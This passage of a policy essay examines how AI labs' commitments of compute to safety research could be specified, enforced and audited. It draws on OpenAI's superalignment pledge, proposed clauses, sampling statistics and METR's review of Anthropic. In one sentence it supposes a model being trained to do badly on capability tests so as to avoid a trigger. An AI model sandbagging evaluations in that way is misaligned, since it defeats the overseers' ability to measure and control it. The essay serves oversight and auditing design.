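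OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had replied publicly to Leike that the company needed to keep improving its safety work and that rigorous testing was essential. The 20 percent doesn't appear in the passages Kahn quotes from their reply.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed with one another and with Leike, so the team was almost certainly short of compute. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the company never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, which could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as a fifth of "today's secured computing power", while the South China Morning Post wrote of compute "secured over the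 next four years", which could include everything OpenAI was going to buy.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its total every year. The table shows how many units alignment would get under each reading.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 compute, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
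| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

Under the most generous reading, alignment gets 15 times as much compute as under the least generous. Even 20 units every year would be just 2.5 percent of the company's compute by the fourth year, because the promise covered only compute secured "to date".

According to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute. If that secondhand figure is right and refers to the 2023 total, the team was well short under three of the four readings of the commitment and on schedule under the other.

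### The terms OpenAI left out

A commitment needs at least ten terms. OpenAI set some of them, but mostly too loosely to test.

| Term | What OpenAI specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Compute | Whether to count chips, chip-hours or cost |
| Total | Compute secured by July 2023 | Whether chips on order counted |
| Eligible work | Alignment of superintelligence | How much of other teams' work counted, since "many teams" were to contribute |
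| Exclusions | Safety work on current models such as ChatGPT | How to divide work that served both |
| Start date | None | When the first compute was due |
| Averaging period | Four years | The minimum for each year |
| Trigger for a higher share | None | Whether the amount would rise with the danger |
| Source of the resources | None | Whether products or capability research would give up compute |
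| Reporting | A plan to share research results | Who would publish the compute figures, and when |
| Consequence of a breach | None | What OpenAI would owe if it fell short |

A long averaging period lets a lab put off safety work, but a very short one penalizes it for every large training run. A commitment can address both problems by setting one minimum for the year and a lower one for each quarter. Suppose safety must get at least 20 percent of research compute over the year and 12 percent in every quarter. If a lab's research compute held steady and it gave safety 12 percent for three quarters, it would have to give 44 percent in the fourth.

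The trigger should depend on the lab's most capable model, released or not. Otherwise a lab could postpone the higher share by keeping its best model for internal use. A lab might also train a model to do badly on the tests that set off the trigger. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested skills and seeing how much it improves.

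A trigger also has to specify where the compute goes. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that once automated research passes a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move resources from the risky work either to spreading AI's benefits or to making further automation safer. A lab could satisfy this by serving more customers, without doing any additional safety research. That may be fine for slowing AI down, but it doesn't commit the lab to spending a set share of its resources on safety.

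Percentages reported alone can be misread. Anthropic published two figures for its research compute in September 2026, 6 percent and 12 percent, and news outlets disagree about what the second one measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of AI-led research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-led research's share of all research compute. Reporting the chip-hours in every category along with the percentages would prevent this confusion.

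The lab also shouldn't be able to redact the figures needed to check whether it has complied. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This arrangement is reasonable for research secrets, but a lab's total chip-hours for safety and capability reveal much less about how to build a model.

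### Three ways to reach 20 percent

Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute for safety research and 94 for capability research, the split Anthropic's 6 percent would imply if everything else were capability research. The lab promises to raise safety's share to 20 percent of research compute, which it could do in three ways.

| Method | Safety | Capability | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
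| Now | 6 | 94 | 100 | 6% |
| Add 17.5 units to safety | 23.5 | 94 | 117.5 | 20% |
| Move 14 units from capability to safety | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Cut capability by 70 units | 6 | 24 | 30 | 20% |

Adding compute for safety nearly quadruples safety research without slowing capability research. Cutting capability research by 70 units slows AI development a great deal but adds no safety research. Moving 14 units from capability to safety research both expands safety research and slows AI development, though less than the other two options do. People who agree on "20 percent" may therefore want very different things, so the commitment has to specify where the compute comes from.

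The answer also depends on what the total includes. If the lab uses another 100 units to serve customers and promises 20 percent of all compute, meeting the promise by moving units from capability to safety takes 34 units instead of 14. Cutting capability research without adding to safety can't meet it, because even with no capability research left, safety would have only 6 of the remaining 106 units.

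Anthropic has recently moved some staff in the way the third row describes. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, by the end of November 2026 it had transferred dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. Anthropic could have kept a promise to hire 100 safety researchers without taking anyone off the capability teams.

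### A floor for safety or a cap on capability

A floor, or minimum share for safety, doesn't stop a growing lab from speeding up its capability research. If the lab in the example doubles its research compute to 200 units, it can meet a 20 percent floor with 40 units of safety research and 160 of capability research, which is 70 percent more capability research than now. A cap of 80 units on capability research would prevent this, but it would allow the lab to cut safety research to nothing.

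Lifland and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, suggest, as an example, that frontier companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Together, these minimums would cap capability research at 5 percent. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would leave no compute for capability research, which would amount to a pause.

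The customer floor would be a big change. Paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so the company would probably have to cut its prices a lot for customers to use 70 percent. The floor also needs exclusions, because a lab could otherwise have a friendly company use its models to generate training data, count this as serving a customer, and then buy the data back. Lifland and colleagues would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from customers.

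The safety floor proposal would avoid most arguments about which work qualifies by requiring the company to publish the results of everything it did with its safety compute, along with most of the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and rise to 25 percent once the rules worked.

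This should discourage relabeling, but it doesn't remove the incentive completely. A lab that finds a way to run models for 10 percent less saves money even if everyone else can copy the method. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that a company might keep its best models and code out of its safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the research less useful. Their forecast assumes that the 25 percent for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 percent for capability research would.

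Others prefer a cap on research compute. Dean and Larsen would limit capability research to 15 percent of compute. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute, a progressive tax on R&D compute below the cap, and a limit on the size of single training runs. If the total includes safety research, this scheme also needs a minimum for safety research, because a lab that has to cut research to stay under the cap has a commercial reason to cut safety work first.

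*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. Dario Amodei's proposals include neither a safety floor nor a cap on compute. Parekh explains that pacing the frontier would use capability thresholds to block the training or deployment of models that lack matching gains in safety and security. The advantage is that this depends on results instead of spending, but somebody has to decide what counts as a matching gain, which is harder than counting chip-hours.

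The speed limit is easier to test. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. An auditor with the company's logs could check whether anyone used a new model for capability research in its first 14 days. The auditor would still need to know which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety or security work, because that work is exempt from the wait.

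Fourteen days is a short wait, however. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits would delay that AI by only 84 days. The delay would probably be shorter, since the lab can keep doing research with its previous model. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But he also calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, so it could end them. Anthropic's promise is fairly precise, unlike OpenAI's, but it is also smaller.

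### Waste, and floors that become ceilings

A lab can meet a floor on safety compute without learning anything. For example, a lab that is 17 units short near the end of a quarter could run the same safety test thousands of times. Raising the floor in steps and letting the lab carry a small shortfall into the next quarter both give it time to find useful projects. Lifland and colleagues would also let companies meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which makes sense if those groups have good experiments that they lack the compute to run.

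A floor can also lead a lab to reduce its safety effort. A lab that devotes 25 percent of its effort to safety may notice that the law requires only 20, cut its share to 20, and still truthfully announce that it complies. There is no good evidence yet about how often AI labs would do this, but competition gives them a reason to. The commitment can make it harder by requiring the lab to explain publicly any fall in the share, even if the share stays above the floor.

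Courts could make the problem worse by treating 20 percent as proof that a lab had taken reasonable care. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law. Both positions would help keep the minimum from becoming the most a lab does.

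### Results to publish with the share

Because a lab can spend its safety compute badly, it should publish some results along with the share of compute that goes to safety. It is especially useful to know which safety tests its models passed and failed, which serious findings it hasn't resolved, how long it took to fix the others, and who could delay a release.

The number of problems fixed is not enough to test a safety commitment, because it doesn't show how many remain. Amodei says Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, partly because it delayed training its next model. If the company found 20,000 issues, about 2,000 remain, but if it found 60,000, about 42,000 remain. The count also doesn't separate trivial issues from dangerous ones.

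Averages can hide the worst cases. If a lab finds ten problems, fixes nine within a week and leaves a severe one open for a year, its median time to fix a problem is still a week or less. The lab should also report the age of its oldest unresolved severe problem.

Fining a lab for having many unresolved findings would be a mistake, because the easiest way to have fewer is to look less hard for problems. For the same reason, a lab should report both how many tests it ran and the percentage its models passed, and someone outside the lab should choose some of the tests.

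The lab should name the person who can delay a release or a training run, and publish each request for a delay and its outcome. The Columbia disaster and the 737 MAX crashes are good reasons to want this. A year without requests might mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to ask, so an auditor should interview the safety staff. A delay may also need stated conditions for ending it. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and promised to wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Unless it publishes the progress it requires, outsiders can't tell in January whether it has kept that promise.

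### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The law doesn't set a safety share, but a lab that wrote one into its framework would break the law if it missed that target. Dean and Larsen recommend disclosing compute in this framework as a first step.

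The law is weak in two respects. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025, raising safety's share from 6 percent to 20 percent would have cost about $574 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the cost.

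The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating safety resources. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. But "appropriate" isn't a number, so a lab and a regulator could argue for years about whether the lab had complied. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, under which fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion if its third-quarter revenue is annualized.

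The main bills before the US Congress in early December 2026 would create a regulator to evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. They mostly address how dangerous a model is rather than how much its developer spends on safety. Democrats take control of Congress in January and are likely to push for more regulation, but one academic quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto it.

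For now, enforcement would have to come mainly from a contract or a public promise with its own penalties. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to move into financial reports as soon as possible, because false statements there carry liability. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, could do this voluntarily.

### A model clause

The right-hand column below can be read as one clause. The numbers are placeholders, chosen to show how the terms work together.

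| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Unit | The Company will measure compute in chip-hours, converted to Nvidia H100 equivalents at published rates. |
| Total | "Research compute" means all compute used for safety research and capability research, including compute that contractors use for the Company. |
| Eligible work | Work counts as safety research if the Company recorded its safety purpose before it began and it has minimal effects on capability. All other research counts as capability research. |
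| Exclusions | Safeguards, security, customer service and idle chips count toward neither safety research nor the total. |
| Start date | The commitment begins on 1 April 2027. The baseline is the average quarter of 2026. |
| Share and averaging period | Safety research will receive at least 20 percent of research compute in every 12 months and at least 12 percent in every quarter. |
| Trigger | The yearly minimum rises to 25 percent 90 days after any Company model, released or not, scores 185 on the version of the ECI in use at the start date. |
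| Source of the resources | In every quarter, safety research will use at least three times its baseline chip-hours, and capability research will use no more than its baseline. |
| Reporting | Within 30 days of each quarter's end, the Company will publish the chip-hours in each category, its estimated error, and descriptions of 30 safety projects chosen at random in proportion to compute. It may not redact these figures or punish staff who report a breach. An independent auditor will check them. |
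| Results | The same report will list tests run and failed, unresolved severe findings and their ages, times to fix, and every request to delay a release or training run, with its outcome. |
| Consequence of a breach | The Company will add one and a half times any shortfall to the next quarter's safety research. Until it has done so, it may not begin training a more capable model. |
| Changes | The Company will give 12 months' public notice before weakening any term. Compliance is no defense against liability for harm. |

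If the lab used 6 units for safety research and 94 for capability research in its baseline quarter, it could comply by adding 17.5 units to safety or by moving 14 units from capability to safety. It couldn't comply by cutting capability research to 24 units and leaving safety at 6, because safety must have at least 18 units.

Labs would probably object most to the limit on capability research. A negotiator who only wants more safety work could drop the limit and keep the other terms, but a lab that doubled its research compute could then do much more capability research than before.

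The ban on redaction and the protection for staff address problems in the OpenAI case. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it. With quarterly reports, outsiders could have seen the team's compute by the end of October 2023 instead of relying on leaks in May 2024.

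"Minimal effects on capability" is the phrase most likely to cause disputes. If the lab reports 20 units of safety research out of 100 and the auditor reclassifies 3 of them as capability research, the share falls to 17 percent. If the lab expects the auditor to reclassify 15 percent of its safety compute, it should aim for a reported share of about 23.5 percent to keep 20 percent after the audit.

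## Auditing the reported share

A reported safety share can be wrong because the lab mislabeled some of its compute or because some compute is missing from its records. Lifland points out that an auditor has to check for both. If a lab promised 20 percent of its research compute to safety and reports exactly that share, the auditor has to trace the figure back to individual jobs on individual chips. Dean and Larsen have published the most detailed plan for doing this.

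### From the logs to a published share

The lab first logs every workload. For a research job, the log records the job's owner, the type of chip, the time it ran, and the code and datasets it used. It also records whether an AI agent started the job and which other jobs and agents the job started, so an auditor can trace work that no person launched directly. For a customer's request, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text and, unless the customer's contract forbids the lab to keep it, the transcript.

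The lab then converts the hours on all its chips to a common unit. The table shows two weeks at an invented lab.

| Work | Hours logged | H100 equivalents per chip | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 300,000 | 1 | 300,000 |
| Capability experiments | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Capability training run | 400,000 | 2.5 | 1,000,000 |
| Customers and safeguards | 320,000 | 2.5 | 800,000 |
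| Total | 1,220,000 | – | 2,300,000 |

Safety research takes a third of the research hours (300/900), but 20 percent when those hours are converted to H100-hours (300/1,500). If the lab rated its newer chips at 2 H100s each instead of 2.5, the share would be 23 percent. Dean and Larsen therefore want labs to publish their conversion ratios.

Next, AI classifiers and people sort the jobs, counting anything that helps capability as capability research. Some customer service also needs checking, because a lab may train its next model on the resulting text. Dean and Larsen mark customer service used this way separately and count it toward capability.

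The auditor's last check is on idle machines. If the invented lab has the equivalent of 7,440 H100s, it has about 2.5 million H100-hours available in two weeks, or 200,000 more than it logged. Repairs, spare machines and new racks might explain the gap, but the auditor should ask for evidence. If the missing hours went to capability research, safety's share would be 17.6 percent (300,000 of 1.7 million hours).

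The lab publishes the resulting split, how it made the estimate, the estimate's likely error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 safety projects. The percentages in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure illustrate the format and aren't estimates for any lab.

### The 6 percent error estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. The estimate assumes that labs accept these measures and that the measures work. No lab has tested the whole system, and in the blog version Dean and Larsen write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

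The size of the 6 percent error also depends on the total it is a percentage of. If the total is the compute labeled as safety research, a reported share of 20 percent could really be 18.8 percent. If it is all research compute, the share could be 14 percent. If it is all compute, the error would be larger than the 4 percent that goes to safety research in the sample disclosure. A contract that sets an error limit should therefore specify the total.

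Some misreporting would be deliberate. Dean and Larsen worry about executives who lie, staff who conspire without the leadership knowing, and companies that follow the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose. The last can happen without an outright lie, so an auditor who finds an error can't assume it was either an honest mistake or fraud, and should look for other errors of the same kind.

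Physical measurements could make it harder to hide work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current going into a chip and compared it with a recording of permitted work. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods in which the chip was secretly training a model, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a data center would need a much lower rate or a quick way to dismiss them. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, and it can't distinguish training for safety from training for capability.

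Cryptography has a similar limit. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a way for a company to prove which model produced a response, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving a response adds 70 to 95 times the cost of producing it. A lab could still afford to prove one response in a thousand, which would add about 7 to 10 percent to the cost of serving customers. But the proof only identifies the model, so someone still has to read the project files to decide whether the work was safety research.

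### Checking a sample of projects

An auditor probably can't read every project's files, so suppose they draw a sample of 30 from the projects the lab has labeled as safety research. They weight the draw by compute, so a project with ten times as much compute is ten times as likely to be picked. The share of the sample that is mislabeled then estimates the share of reported safety compute that is mislabeled, which is the figure the auditor needs.

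The auditor finds that 3 of the 30 projects are really capability research. The estimated error rate is therefore 10 percent, which lowers the estimated safety share from the reported 20 percent to 18 percent. But 30 is a small sample. An auditor would find exactly 3 errors about one time in eight if the true rate were 5 percent, and about one time in thirteen if it were 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2 to 27 percent, so the true share could be from about 15 to 20 percent.

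The table shows what happens if the auditor checks more projects and still finds that a tenth are mislabeled.

| Projects checked | Mislabeled | 95% interval for the error rate | True share if the lab reports 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2–27% | 14.7–19.6% |
| 120 | 12 | 5–17% | 16.6–18.9% |
| 300 | 30 | 7–14% | 17.2–18.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8–12% | 17.6–18.4% |

Checking four times as many projects roughly halves the width of the interval. If each project takes one person a day, 300 projects would take five people 12 weeks. AI could do a first pass, but an auditor using the same model as the lab is likely to make the same mistakes as the lab.

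An auditor can narrow the interval with less work by checking all the biggest projects and sampling the rest. Suppose the ten biggest use 60 percent of the lab's safety compute and all ten are genuine. If 3 of 30 projects sampled from the rest are mislabeled, the estimated overall error rate is 4 percent, and the true share is probably between 17.9 and 19.8 percent. Checking these 40 projects gives a narrower range than checking 120 random ones.

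The contract should also specify who bears the remaining uncertainty. A regulator could require the bottom of the interval to be at least 20 percent. A lab with a 10 percent error rate would then have to report about 27 percent if the auditor checked 30 projects, but only about 23 percent with 300. That gives the lab a good reason to pay for the larger sample. The auditor also needs other records, because sampling cannot reveal compute that is missing from the logs.

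### Logs, accounts, payroll and interviews

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute logs | Which jobs ran, on which chips and for whom | Compute outside the logs; the real purpose of a job | High: code, data and unreleased models |
| Audited accounts | What the lab paid for chips, cloud services and staff | How it divided them between safety and capability | Low for totals, which listed companies publish anyway |
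| Payroll | Who worked on which team, and when they moved | What they did there | Moderate: pay and personal details |
| Staff interviews | Why a project began, and whether managers refused requests for chips | Exact amounts | Moderate to high, depending on the questions |

The accounts are most useful for finding compute missing from the lab's logs. If the invented lab logs work on the equivalent of 7,440 H100s but its invoices and leases cover 8,000, it has to explain the other 560. Auditors can also use payroll to spot possible relabeling. If a lab reports three times as much safety compute as last year but has the same ten people on its safety team, it may have found a good use for AI agents, or it may have relabeled a training run as safety work.

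Interviews are good for finding out what to investigate but much worse for measuring anything. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had turned down its alignment team's requests for chips only after staff told a reporter. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a later case in which Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the improvement in the company's overall pace at about two times. An auditor who asked staff what fraction of their work was for safety might get answers just as far off.

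Logs are the best evidence about the split, but a rival could learn a lot from them about building a better model. Auditors could examine them in a secure enclave, a protected environment where they can read sensitive records without taking copies away. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Carly Tryens, who calls this a middle ground "between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'". The European Union's code of practice already requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Tryens argues that rules like this require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

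### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, and a promise of an "independent audit" should name one. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests enough of the evidence to give an opinion that the figure is correct in all material respects. US listed companies need this for their annual accounts. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly questions managers and looks for odd changes in the numbers, then reports only finding nothing to suggest the figure is wrong. Companies usually get this for their quarterly accounts.

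Limited assurance on a safety share would probably catch an arithmetic mistake or a sudden unexplained jump, but probably not a capability project with a convincing safety title, because nobody would have read the code. Reasonable assurance costs more, and checking 30 projects isn't enough if the standard is strict. An auditor would have to check 59 projects and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the safety compute is mislabeled.

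The audit also needs to define a "material" error, meaning one large enough for readers to care about. The threshold should be a percentage of safety compute. An accountant might set it at 5 percent of all research compute, but if the safety share is 20 percent, that would be a quarter of the safety compute. A sensible arrangement would be limited assurance each quarter, when a fast answer is useful, and reasonable assurance once a year.

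The auditor's independence matters too. Companies normally pay the firms that audit their accounts, which gives those firms a reason to keep the client happy. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives. By contrast, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), which OpenAI paid for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reports that California had passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification could help a lab's critics and its managers agree on an auditor, but it wouldn't solve the problem of who pays the auditor.

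### False figures in a securities filing

If the share appears in a company's financial reports, as Dean and Larsen want, a false figure can lead to lawsuits or criminal charges. Under US law, investors can sue over a false statement that was important to their decision if the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake in the registration statement for a sale of new shares. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Dean and Larsen expect this kind of liability to make companies check their figures carefully, since the chief executive and the board will want to be sure they aren't lying.

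Securities laws compensate investors, not people whom an unsafe model might hurt, so a court may decide that a false safety share didn't matter to investors. These laws also protect a company's predictions more than its statements about the past. A listed company that writes "we expect to give safety 20 percent" alongside suitable warnings has a good defense if it falls short, but it has no such defense if it writes "we gave safety 20 percent last quarter" and the true figure was 12. A negotiator should therefore ask for a report of what the lab has already done.

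A safety share published in a financial report may also be unaudited. The auditor's opinion covers the financial statements, and the share would most likely appear in the discussion around them, so the lab would have to commission separate assurance.

### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the best public evidence on how much an outside auditor can see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 staff members and put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. That is only about half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

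Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from training, the compute used for each kind of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. An auditor of the safety share would need similar access. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Brinsa reports that METR still got more than it had expected.

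The access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but readers couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two. A lab that reports "over 20 percent for safety" could be leaving out similar uncertainty.

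After Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers could still see METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and its warning that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. They could also follow the analysis of benchmark scores, which gave 1.9 times, or 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. They couldn't check the rest, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

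That judgment deserves a fair amount of trust. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, METR noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions, a worry that an auditor with a legal right of access wouldn't have.

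A report with no redactions doesn't necessarily come from a better audit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication but redacted nothing. One likely reason is that METR had seen much less that Anthropic would want to redact.

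Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed its 6 percent safety share. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capability and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. This account comes from a single secondary source, and Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason for stopping, such as lack of time. When Anthropic published the 6 percent figure in September, it said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, so the check may still happen.

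Secrecy will probably be the main obstacle to an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. But an auditor could confirm the safety share without revealing how many chips the lab has. If safety research used 6 units of compute in the baseline quarter and 20 units now, the auditor could set the baseline to 100 and report the current figure as 333. The auditor could do the same for capability research, and give the chip-hours only to a regulator.
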